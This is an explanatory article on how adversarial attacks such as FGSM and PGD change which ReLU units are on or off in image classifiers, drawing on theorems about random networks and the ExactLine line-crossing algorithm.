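# How adversarial perturbations change activation patterns in piecewise-linear neural networks

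## Activation patterns, flips and how they are counted

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is a piecewise-linear function. The space of possible inputs divides into many pieces, and on each piece the whole network, however deep, computes a single linear function plus a constant. The piece an input lies in depends on which units are on and which are off.

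An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. In a photograph, the change may be too faint for a person to notice. In a ReLU network, the perturbation can move the input within one piece, where the network is linear, or it can switch units on or off and move the input into a piece with a different linear function. Researchers have asked how many units switch under attack, in which layers, and whether the switching causes the error or only accompanies it. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers.

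### Patterns, regions and boundaries

Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, called its pre-activation z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The unit is on when z > 0 and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists the state of every unit for that input, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

The pattern determines the linear function. A ReLU in effect multiplies its pre-activation by one or by zero, and Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, collect these multipliers for layer l on the diagonal of a matrix D_l. If W_0 to W_L are the weight matrices of a network with L hidden layers, then for every input with the same pattern

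f(x) = Kx + c, where K = W_L D_L W_(L−1) D_(L−1) … W_1 D_1 W_0,

and c gathers the contributions of the biases. No ReLU remains in the formula, only matrix products.

A set of inputs that share one activation pattern is loosely called a linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call this set an activation region and keep "linear region" for a connected part of input space where the slope is constant. The two can differ, for instance when a whole layer is off and many patterns yield the same constant output, but for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the looser usage makes little difference. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that every activation region is convex, so no unit flips along the straight line between two inputs with the same pattern.

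Regions meet at region boundaries, the inputs at which some unit's pre-activation is zero. For a unit in the first hidden layer, these inputs form a hyperplane. For a unit in a later layer, they form what Hanin and Rolnick call a bent hyperplane, which is flat inside each region defined by the earlier layers and bends only where it meets an earlier unit's boundary. Pérez-Corral and colleagues prove that region boundaries have no volume unless the weights are degenerate, so almost every input has a small ball around it in which the activation pattern is constant.

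A flip is a change in one unit's state between two inputs. When a ReLU unit flips, the slope of the network's output changes, so the output responds differently to further movement. The output itself does not jump, because ReLU is continuous and the unit's pre-activation is zero at the boundary. The flip's effect on the output therefore starts at zero and grows with the distance that the pre-activation travels past zero. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves that if two patterns differ in one unit, their matrices K differ by a matrix of rank one, so a single flip alters the network's response along only one input direction.

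The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Crossing it changes the predicted class, whether or not any unit flips. The decision distance of an input is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted class. This length depends on the norm used. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate.

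Near a given input u, both kinds of boundary have distances in closed form. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, write the network around u as a linear function with one row W_j and one constant b_j per class. The L2 distance from u to the boundary between its class k and another class j, as long as the pattern holds, is

|(W_j − W_k)u + b_j − b_k| / ‖W_j − W_k‖.

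The distance to the nearest region boundary is the smallest |z_i(u)| / ‖∇z_i(u)‖ over all units i. If the distance to the decision boundary, minimised over the classes j, is smaller than this, the nearest adversarial example lies inside the region and needs no flip. Otherwise it may lie outside. No adversarial example lies closer than the smaller of the two distances, and Singla and Feizi use this distance as a certificate of robustness.

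### How an attack chooses its direction

Szegedy and co-authors first posed the search for adversarial examples as minimising the L2 norm of a perturbation that gives the input a chosen wrong label. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they used optimisation because random sampling around an image rarely finds such a perturbation.

A much cheaper method came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, as part of their argument that linearity explains the phenomenon. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, a perturbation η raises the loss by the sum of g_i η_i. Each term is largest when η_i has the sign of g_i and the full size ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore takes one step,

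x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

In one demonstration, a perturbation of size ε = 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

FGSM uses the slope at the clean input and nothing else. If units flip on the way, the slope changes and the step may no longer point in the best direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each iteration takes a small step of size α and then projects the result back into the budget:

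x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and Π resets any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range. The runs usually begin at a random point within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the final losses were tightly concentrated, yet the end points were far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. Two successful runs on one image may thus switch different units, and a flip count belongs to a particular run of a particular attack as much as to the image.

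### A network with two units

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1,

and let the output be f = 2 ReLU(z₁) − 3 ReLU(z₂) − 0.4. The predicted class is the sign of f.

At the input (0.8, 0.6), z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 0.1, so both units are on and f = 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. The gradient of f is 2(1, 1) − 3(1, −1) = (−1, 5), whose length is about 5.10, so the decision boundary is 0.1/5.10, or about 0.020, away. The nearest region boundary belongs to unit 2 and is 0.1/√2, or about 0.071, away. An attacker can therefore reach the decision boundary without changing any unit's state. FGSM lowers f by 6ε, where 6 is the sum of the absolute slopes (1 + 5), so it also reaches the decision boundary, at an ε of about 0.017.

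The input (0.72, 0.63) behaves differently. Here z₁ = 0.35, z₂ = −0.01 and f = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Unit 2 is barely off, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (2, 2). The gradient step lowers both coordinates by ε and f by 4ε, so f reaches 0 at ε = 0.075. The step flips no units, because lowering both coordinates equally leaves x₁ − x₂, and therefore z₂, unchanged.

Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount brings the output to zero with a smaller change in each coordinate than the gradient step required. For the first 0.005, the output stays at 0.3 because z₁ is constant and unit 2 is still off. Unit 2 then turns on, which changes the slope from (2, 2) to (−1, 5) without a jump in the output. From there, f falls by six times the further change in each coordinate, and it reaches zero at a perturbation of (+0.055, −0.055).

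| Clean input | Step to the decision boundary | L2 length | z₁ and z₂ afterwards | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | shortest in L2: (+0.004, −0.019) | 0.020 | 0.385, 0.123 | none |
| (0.80, 0.60) | FGSM: (+0.017, −0.017) | 0.024 | 0.400, 0.133 | none |
| (0.72, 0.63) | FGSM: (−0.075, −0.075) | 0.106 | 0.200, −0.010 | none |
| (0.72, 0.63) | equal and opposite: (+0.055, −0.055) | 0.078 | 0.350, 0.100 | unit 2 turns on |
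| (0.72, 0.63) | shortest in L2: (+0.013, −0.063) | 0.065 | 0.299, 0.066 | unit 2 turns on |

The certificate of Singla and Feizi is exact at (0.8, 0.6). At (0.72, 0.63) it equals the distance to unit 2's boundary, about 0.007, which is roughly a ninth of the true distance to the decision boundary. A nearby region boundary means that the local slope holds only over a short distance, but it is not evidence that the class is about to change.

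The same input shows why random starts can help. With a budget of ε = 0.06, FGSM ends at (0.66, 0.57), where f = 0.06 and the class has not changed. PGD from the clean input ends at the same corner because unit 2 stays off throughout, so the gradient is (2, 2) at every step. A random start has about a 42% chance of landing where unit 2 is on, and small steps from there lead to (0.78, 0.57), where f = −0.03. The flip makes this smaller attack possible, while flips play no part in the error at (0.8, 0.6). Real networks have inputs of both kinds in unknown proportion, so flips need to be counted.

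### Four measures of change

The flip rate is the fraction of units whose state differs between the clean and the perturbed input. It is best computed separately for each layer, because layers differ greatly in width. If 2% of the units flip in a layer of 10,000 and 40% flip in a layer of 100, the combined rate is 2.4%, which hides the large change in the narrow layer. Researchers should also state which two inputs they are comparing. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), for example, reports the percentage of ReLUs that flip in a single iteration of an attack, which stays fairly small on average. Adding these percentages over all iterations does not give the change from the clean image to the finished attack, because some units flip back.

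The flip rate counts all flips equally, whether a unit goes from −0.001 to +0.001 or from −5 to +5, and whether its influence on the class scores is zero or decisive. It also leaves out changes in units that stay on, however large, and these changes account for the entire effect in the first row of the table above.

The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. It equals the whole-network flip rate multiplied by the number of units, so it has the same limitations. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, note that in a network with one hidden layer it also equals the number of unit hyperplanes that the straight segment between the two inputs crosses. The segment crosses each hyperplane at most once, so no unit can flip and then flip back.

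The equality fails with a second hidden layer. For example, we can add a third unit to the small network, in a second layer, with f as its pre-activation, and move the input in a straight line from (0.5, 0.6) to (1.0, 0.6).

| x₁ | Units on | Hamming distance from the start | Boundaries crossed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
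| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |

Unit 3 turns on and then off again. Comparing the two end points therefore gives a Hamming distance of one and a second-layer flip rate of zero, although the line crosses three region boundaries, two of them in the second layer. The crossing count includes all three. Because activation regions are convex, the crossing count is zero whenever the two end patterns are identical. A unit can therefore flip and flip back along a straight line only if some other unit flips and stays flipped, as unit 2 does here.

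Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens between real images. They sampled points along straight lines between images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and recorded each point's Hamming distance from the start. Their folding measure is one minus the ratio of the largest distance reached to the total number of flips along the way. It is 1 − 2/3, or one third, for the walk in the table, and zero in any network with one hidden layer. About 35% of the paths between digits showed some folding in a network of two layers with 30 units each, and about 44% did in one of three layers with 20 units each. With layers ten times as wide, the shares rose to 97% and 99%. So in all but the smallest networks, the Hamming distance between two distant images nearly always undercounts the crossings. *The Space Between*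 (2025) illustrates a related effect, in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region that lies between them. However, adversarial perturbations are far shorter than the paths between digits, and Lewandowski and colleagues leave the path from an image to its adversarial version for future work.

Counting crossings at sampled points along the line can miss a unit that flips twice between neighbouring samples, and exact counts need special algorithms. The straight line is also a convention, and the crooked path that PGD follows may cross different boundaries. Like the other counts, the crossing count does not measure how much each flip matters.

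The last common measure is the share of inputs for which a unit is on, computed over a whole dataset. Researchers compare this share for clean images with the share for attacked ones. The comparison can show that a unit's flips run mostly in one direction, which the flip rate doesn't show. But it ignores which attacked image came from which clean one. Suppose an attack turns a unit off for every image that had it on, and on for every image that had it off. If the unit was on for half of the images, its share stays at 50% while its flip rate is 100%. The size of the change in the share is only a lower bound on the unit's flip rate.

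### The random baseline

Any large enough perturbation flips some units, even if it doesn't change the predicted class, and random noise usually doesn't change it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random perturbations five times as large, in the L2 norm, as the smallest successful attack found on each image typically changed the class of fewer than 5% of the images. If an attack and random noise of the same size each flip 3% of a network's units, the number of flips can't be what distinguishes the attack from the noise. An attack's flip rate is therefore of very little use unless it is compared with the rate for random noise of the same size.

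Whether random noise is the same size as an attack depends on the norm and on how the noise is drawn. FGSM moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, so its perturbation has L2 length ε√n when all n pixels move. Noise that adds or subtracts ε at random in each pixel matches this in both the L2 and the L∞ norm. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of that L2 length, so using it as the baseline makes the number of units an attack flips look more unusual than it is. Gaussian noise of equal L2 length exceeds ε in roughly a third of the pixels.

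A simple model gives a formula for how many flips random noise should produce. In this model, a unit's pre-activation z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the perturbation shifts it by an independent Gaussian amount d with mean zero and standard deviation t. The unit flips when z and z + d have opposite signs.

Write z = s·a and d = t·b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. The point (a, b) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The unit is on before the perturbation if the point lies in the half-plane a > 0, and on afterwards if it lies in the half-plane s·a + t·b > 0. The edges of these half-planes are lines through the origin, at an angle of arctan(t/s) to each other. The points where the two signs disagree fill two opposite wedges of that angle, out of a full turn of 2π, so

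P(flip) = 2·arctan(t/s) / 2π = arctan(t/s) / π.

When the spread of the shift is a tenth of the spread of the pre-activation (t/s = 0.1), a unit flips with probability 3.2%. The probability rises to 14.8% at t/s = 0.5 and 25% at t/s = 1. It approaches 50% as the shift becomes so large that the new sign hardly depends on the original value. For small shifts the formula is close to t/(πs), so halving t roughly halves the expected number of flips.

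*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the same wedge argument to show that two Gaussian projections at an angle ψ are both positive with probability (π − ψ)/2π. By symmetry, they are both negative with the same probability, so they have opposite signs with probability ψ/π. Chaudhari and Moura apply this result to a whole layer. For a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights and biases, the expected fraction of units whose state differs between two inputs is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after each is given an extra coordinate for the bias. Random noise in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the image, so the tangent of φ is about the length of the noise divided by the length of the image (including the extra coordinate), and this ratio replaces t/s. Noise a tenth as long as the image flips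 about 3.2% of the units in such a layer. With 1,000 independent units, the observed rate would vary around that value with a standard deviation of a little over half a percentage point.

The model's assumptions fail in trained networks, where pre-activations need not be centred on zero and many units are off for most inputs. For small shifts of any distribution, the flip probability is roughly the density of z at zero multiplied by the average absolute shift. A unit whose mean lies two standard deviations below zero is on for about 2.3% of inputs, and at t/s = 0.1 it flips for about 0.4% of them, about an eighth of the predicted rate. A unit whose pre-activations are concentrated near zero would flip more often than predicted. In later layers, the shifts are also affected by flips in earlier layers and are correlated between units, so the number of flips varies more than it would if the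 units were independent.

A perturbation chosen by an attacker violates the independence assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a weight vector has n entries of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the pre-activation by εmn. Random noise has an expected shift of zero, and if the weights have equal magnitude and the noise entries are ±ε with random signs, its typical shift is εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the aligned shift is 28 times as large. But no single perturbation can align with every unit in a layer, and the gradient that directs the attack passes only through units that are on. How far an attack shifts a unit therefore depends on the unit's state. For example, FGSM does not shift unit 2 at all at (0.72, 0.63). An attack may therefore flip more or fewer units than the formula predicts. Comparing the attack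 with random noise of the same norm, on the same trained network and images, controls for the effects of training, so any remaining difference comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

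## Fooling a network while its slope barely changes

A perturbation aligned with a weight vector shifts a linear sum far more than random noise of the same size does. Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to explain adversarial examples as a consequence of near-linearity in deep networks. In their account, designers choose units such as the ReLU because near-linear networks are easy to train, but a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes a little. Researchers had earlier speculated that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

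### The linear explanation

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of the score w·x. If an attacker can change each of the n inputs by at most ε, they can shift the score by at most εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This is the same bound as for a single unit's pre-activation, and it grows with n even when ε is fixed.

Suppose the input is a 32 × 32 colour image, with 3,072 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every weight is randomly +0.02 or −0.02. Most of the terms in w·x cancel, so the score typically has a size of about 0.64. An attacker who moves every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, each in its most damaging direction, shifts the score by 0.24. Three such steps shift it by 0.72, enough to change the class of a typical image. If the directions are random instead, each step shifts the score by only about 0.004.

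Goodfellow and colleagues supported the explanation with results from FGSM. With a budget of ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. If the slope changed unpredictably on the way, a single step along the clean slope would often miss, so these rates favour the linear view. The evidence is indirect, though, because FGSM can succeed after a large change of slope as long as the loss keeps rising. The same kind of maxout network also misclassified only 17.9% of FGSM images after training on such images, although its units were as piecewise-linear as before. (Networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps.)

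### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the dimension argument leaves out the size of the score. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as n grows, the score w·x grows in proportion to n, as does the change caused by the perturbation, so the ratio of the two stays constant.

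One experiment tested whether having more inputs makes a linear classifier easier to fool. It used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. One was trained on the original 28 × 28 images and the other on images enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs made the classifier almost no easier to fool.

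They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker following the gradient has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

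Tanay and Griffin are right that linearity alone does not make a network vulnerable, but their scaling argument holds only when the terms of w·x mostly have the same sign. In the example with 3,072 values, the terms cancel, so the score grows like √n while the attacker's shift grows like n. If every weight were +0.02 instead, the score would be about 31 and the attacker would need an ε of 0.5, half the pixel range. Enlarging an image by interpolation preserves any agreement between weights and pixels, because each new pixel resembles its neighbours. The experiment shows that resolution alone does not create vulnerability, but it doesn't test what happens when the added inputs bring more cancellation.

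Geometry makes the missing condition explicit. For a linear score without a bias, the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the input and the weight vector. The distance is small relative to the input when the two are nearly perpendicular. In the black-and-white problem, measured from the midpoint between the classes, the cosine is about 0.87, and in the random-sign example it is typically about 0.02.

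Tanay and Griffin proposed that training can produce such angles by tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. This brings the boundary close to every image without changing many labels. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then relabels only 0.2% of the data but leaves the typical image about six times closer to the boundary. They found that weak regularisation, a weak penalty on complicated solutions, encourages this tilting. Their account is compatible with near-linearity in the attack itself, since a tilted boundary is still flat, but it also requires the slope to point mostly along directions in which the data hardly vary.

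### Why random weights guarantee vulnerability

With random weights, the near-perpendicular angle is no longer an assumption. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_i ReLU(w_i·x).

Each a_i is +1 or −1 at random, and each entry of w_i is Gaussian with variance 1/d, so every w_i has length about 1. The input x is fixed and has length √d. The predicted class is the sign of f, and the attack is one step along the gradient of f, with its size measured in the L2 norm.

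The output's size |f(x)| is typically about 0.7, however wide the network is. Each pre-activation w_i·x is a standard Gaussian, so its ReLU has a mean square of 1/2. Because the signs a_i are random, the k terms largely cancel, and after division by √k the mean of f² is also 1/2.

The gradient is the sum of a_i w_i/√k over the units that are on, which is about half of them. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient's squared length is about (k/2)(1/k) = 1/2, and its length is about 0.71. If the gradient stayed constant, the decision boundary would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ away, which is around 1, while the input has a length of √d, or 55.4 for d = 3,072.

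The predicted distance again depends on an angle θ, this time between the input and the gradient. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the distance equals ‖x‖·|cos θ|. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that for a fixed input the gradient of such a network points in a uniformly random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, with a cosine of around 1/√d. The predicted distance is therefore below 0.67 for half of all random networks and below 2 for about 95% of them.

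### Flips without a change of slope

All of this assumes that the slope holds over a distance of about 1, and ReLU slopes change abruptly. The arctan formula for random layers gives the number of flips. For an input of length 55.4 and a perturbation of length 1 chosen without regard to the weights, a unit flips with probability

arctan(1/55.4)/π ≈ 0.57%,

which is 57 units in a layer of 10,000. The chance that none of the 10,000 flips is about 10⁻²⁵. The nearest region boundary is typically only about 0.0001 away, so the certificate of Singla and Feizi would be thousands of times smaller than the distance to the decision boundary.

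Yet the slope hardly changes. One flip adds or removes a single vector a_i w_i/√k, whose length is 0.01 when k = 10,000. The 57 vectors have random signs and nearly perpendicular directions, so their sum has length about √57 × 0.01 ≈ 0.076, or 11% of the gradient's length. Most of that 11% is perpendicular to the perturbation, so it has even less effect on the output.

The gradient can therefore stay nearly constant even when some units flip. If no units flip, the network is exactly linear along the whole step. But the attack can work as the linear explanation predicts even with flips, as long as the flipped units contribute little in total. The table below gives expected values for a perturbation of length 1 and a layer of 10,000 units.

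| Inputs | Length of the input | Units that flip | Change in the gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 317 | 25% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 57 | 11% |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour photograph) | 388 | 8 | 4% |

Widening the layer increases the number of flips proportionally but leaves the last column unchanged, because each unit then contributes less to the gradient. The number of flips alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether the network behaved linearly.

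An attacker who sees the weights before choosing a perturbation might look for one that flips units whose vectors reinforce each other. Bubeck and colleagues rule this out by bounding the gradient change for all perturbations up to a given length at once. For wide layers, they cover the set of perturbations with a fine grid. Random cancellation keeps the change small at every grid point, and moving from a grid point to anything near it flips at most 4d units, which have little effect on the gradient when k is much larger than d. For narrower layers, they count the units whose pre-activation at x is close enough to zero to flip, and show that no group of that size can change the gradient much.

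Their theorem applies when the width is at least a multiple of (log d)⁶ and at most roughly exp(d^0.24). One gradient step then changes the sign of f with high probability, and the length of the step does not depend on d or k. However, the bounds are informative only for enormous networks. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, their wide-layer bound on the change in the gradient exceeds 200, while the gradient itself has a length of 0.71.

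Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each architecture, tried 100 random inputs on each, and searched for the smallest gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, such a step existed for every input once d and k exceeded about 50. The required step size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and k grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although they had to be larger before every attack succeeded. They recorded whether the attack succeeded and the length of the gradient, but not the number of activation flips.

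Bubeck and colleagues also note that the attacker can ignore the activation pattern. The sum of a_i w_i over all units, on or off, is a direction that works for any given input with high probability. The output's slope along it is about 0.5 instead of 0.71, so the attacker needs a step about 1.4 times as long.

### More layers

In a deep network, a flip in an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer and can cause more flips there. Bartlett and colleagues separate the layers' contributions by writing the change in gradient between two inputs x and y as a sum with one term per hidden layer. The term for layer j is the product of the slope from layer j to the output at x, the flips in layer j, and the slope from the input to layer j at y. If no unit in a layer flips, that layer's term is zero.

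They then show that every term is small. A small ball of inputs around x stays small, relative to the size of the signal, as it passes through the layers. Few units have a pre-activation close to zero, so few can flip under such a small movement, and the random weights after the layer keep the flipped units from reinforcing each other. Everything that reaches layer j has passed through the narrowest layer before it, so the width of that narrowest layer limits the number of dimensions in which the signals can vary, and hence how many cases the proof has to check.

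The theorem covers networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, ℓ. It requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest. Under that condition, a step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with high probability, and the step's length relative to the input is at most a constant divided by √d. Both the required width and the constant grow quickly with depth. The proof uses a power of 240ℓ, so no real network is wide enough to meet the condition. The theorem therefore explains why vulnerability is typical in the limit of large widths, but it doesn't predict how a particular network of ordinary size will behave.

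Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a network has at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension, and the layers are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost the same for all inputs of equal length. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between different inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after the first layer and about 60° apart after the second, and the angle keeps shrinking. Such a network assigns every input to the same class, so an attacker has no boundary to cross. For an input dimension of 3,072, however, d³ is about 29 billion layers.

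Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this example depends on the network being so one-sided. If a network assigns a substantial share of the inputs to each class, adversarial examples exist for geometric reasons at any depth, at least for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. But the output becomes rougher as depth increases, so a single gradient step may no longer find these adversarial examples.

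### Following the gradient step itself

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and extended the result beyond ReLU. Their theorem holds for any fixed depth, provided that the input dimension and all the widths grow without limit. The activation function must be continuous and not constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. They could cover more networks because they prove only that the output changes almost linearly along the gradient step, whereas the earlier proofs show that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around x.

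For one hidden layer, they calculate that this step changes each pre-activation in two ways, apart from a slight rescaling. One is random noise of the same size that a random perturbation of equal length would produce. The other is a systematic shift that affects only units that are on, moving each in proportion to its output weight and in the direction that brings f closer to zero. With 3,072 inputs, 10,000 units and a step of length 1, the noise is about 0.018 and the systematic shift about 0.014, both tiny compared with a typical pre-activation of 1. The noise nearly cancels in the output, but the 5,000 or so systematic shifts all move f in the same direction and together change it by about 0.71. As in Goodfellow's sum, many small changes add up, here across hidden units instead of pixels. Nearly all of the change in f comes from units that stay on.

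By the same calculation, the gradient step should flip about 65 units in 10,000 at these sizes, compared with 57 for random noise of the same length. As a random layer becomes much wider than its input, the systematic shift of each unit shrinks and the two flip rates become almost equal, although only the attack changes the class.

It is also possible to read off how much the flips matter. For a ReLU layer, the formula of Montanari and Wu reduces to

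f(x′) ≈ f(x) ∓ s · P(a unit is on at both x and x′),

where s is the multiple of the gradient that the attacker adds or subtracts, and the sign is the one that brings f towards zero. A perfectly linear network would have the probability of being on at x, which is 1/2, in place of the last factor. So the flips weaken the attack by exactly the share of on units that turn off. Here that is about 37 out of 5,000, and the step achieves about 0.7% less than the clean slope predicts.

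Montanari and Wu also give explicit success probabilities for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function with bounded slope, such as ReLU. Their bound on the chance of failure includes an unspecified constant times d^(−1/4) + k^(−1/4), and that sum is 0.23 in this example. As with the other theorems, the guarantee applies only to much larger networks.

### What training could change

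These theorems describe untrained networks, and two steps in the argument depend on random weights. Training aligns the gradient with features that separate the classes, so its angle to the input need not be close to 90°. Training also correlates units. If the 57 flipped units in the example all contributed in the same direction, they would change the gradient by 0.57, or 80% of its length, instead of 11%. The flip rate would be the same, but the slope at the clean image would poorly predict the output a short distance away.

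Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite one proof that trained ReLU networks with a single hidden layer are vulnerable. The proof assumes that the trained network classifies every training example correctly, and it covers training sets of at most about √d examples, where d is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 55 images. For image classifiers trained on tens of thousands of images, whether the network stays nearly linear has to be tested by experiment. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this by examining the linear regions between images and their adversarial versions.

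## Counting the flips between an image and its adversarial version

A straight line from an image to its adversarial version passes through one or more linear regions, and only one if the network is exactly linear along it. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) present ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every region boundary on such a line. They use it to test the linear explanation of adversarial examples on trained image classifiers.

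### Finding every crossing on a line

ExactLine takes two inputs, Q and R, and works through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along the line. If unit i has pre-activation q_i at Q and r_i at R, it reaches zero at the fraction

α_i = −q_i / (r_i − q_i)

of the way from Q to R. A fraction outside the range from 0 to 1 means that the unit does not flip between the two inputs, and the algorithm discards it. The remaining fractions are the points at which it cuts the line.

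Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network of two units. The inputs are a person's age and their income in thousands of dollars, and the outputs are a loan-approval score and an additional premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3).

For example, a ReLU network might have two hidden units whose pre-activations change linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The first pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, so it reaches zero 1/3 of the way along the line, where unit 1 turns on. The second falls from 4 to −2, so it reaches zero 2/3 of the way along, where unit 2 turns off. These two flips divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

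The first layer's outputs change at a constant rate within each piece, but the rate changes at every cut. For the second layer, ExactLine therefore applies the same formula to each piece separately, adds the new cuts and moves on to the next layer.

For example, we can add a third unit to the loan network, in a second layer, with pre-activation score + premium − 1.5. This pre-activation is 2.5 at the start, 0.5 at the first cut, −0.5 at the second cut and 0.5 at the end, so it crosses zero in the middle of the second piece and again in the middle of the third.

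| Part of the line | Units on | Hamming distance from the start | Boundaries crossed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 to 5/6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |

The same reasoning limits how many pieces a line can have. Each of the d units in the first layer flips at most once, which gives at most d + 1 pieces. A unit in the second layer can flip at most once in each of those pieces, so two layers give at most (d + 1)² pieces and l layers at most (d + 1)^l. For two layers of 30 units, the limit is 961 pieces, while the Hamming distance between the end points is at most 60.

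Trained networks stay far below this limit. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units never flipped on the lines they examined, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. They also measured lines from an all-black image to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. These lines had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average in three convolutional networks.

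Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They found a stretch of inputs where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back, which a plot based on sampled points had missed.

### Towards an attack and towards noise

To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew two lines from each test image, one to an FGSM image that the network classified differently and one to the original image with a random perturbation of equal size. For each line they computed the density, the number of linear pieces divided by the line's length. For one CIFAR-10 image in a normally trained network, both lines crossed many region boundaries, with a density of 213 towards the FGSM image and 129 in the random direction.

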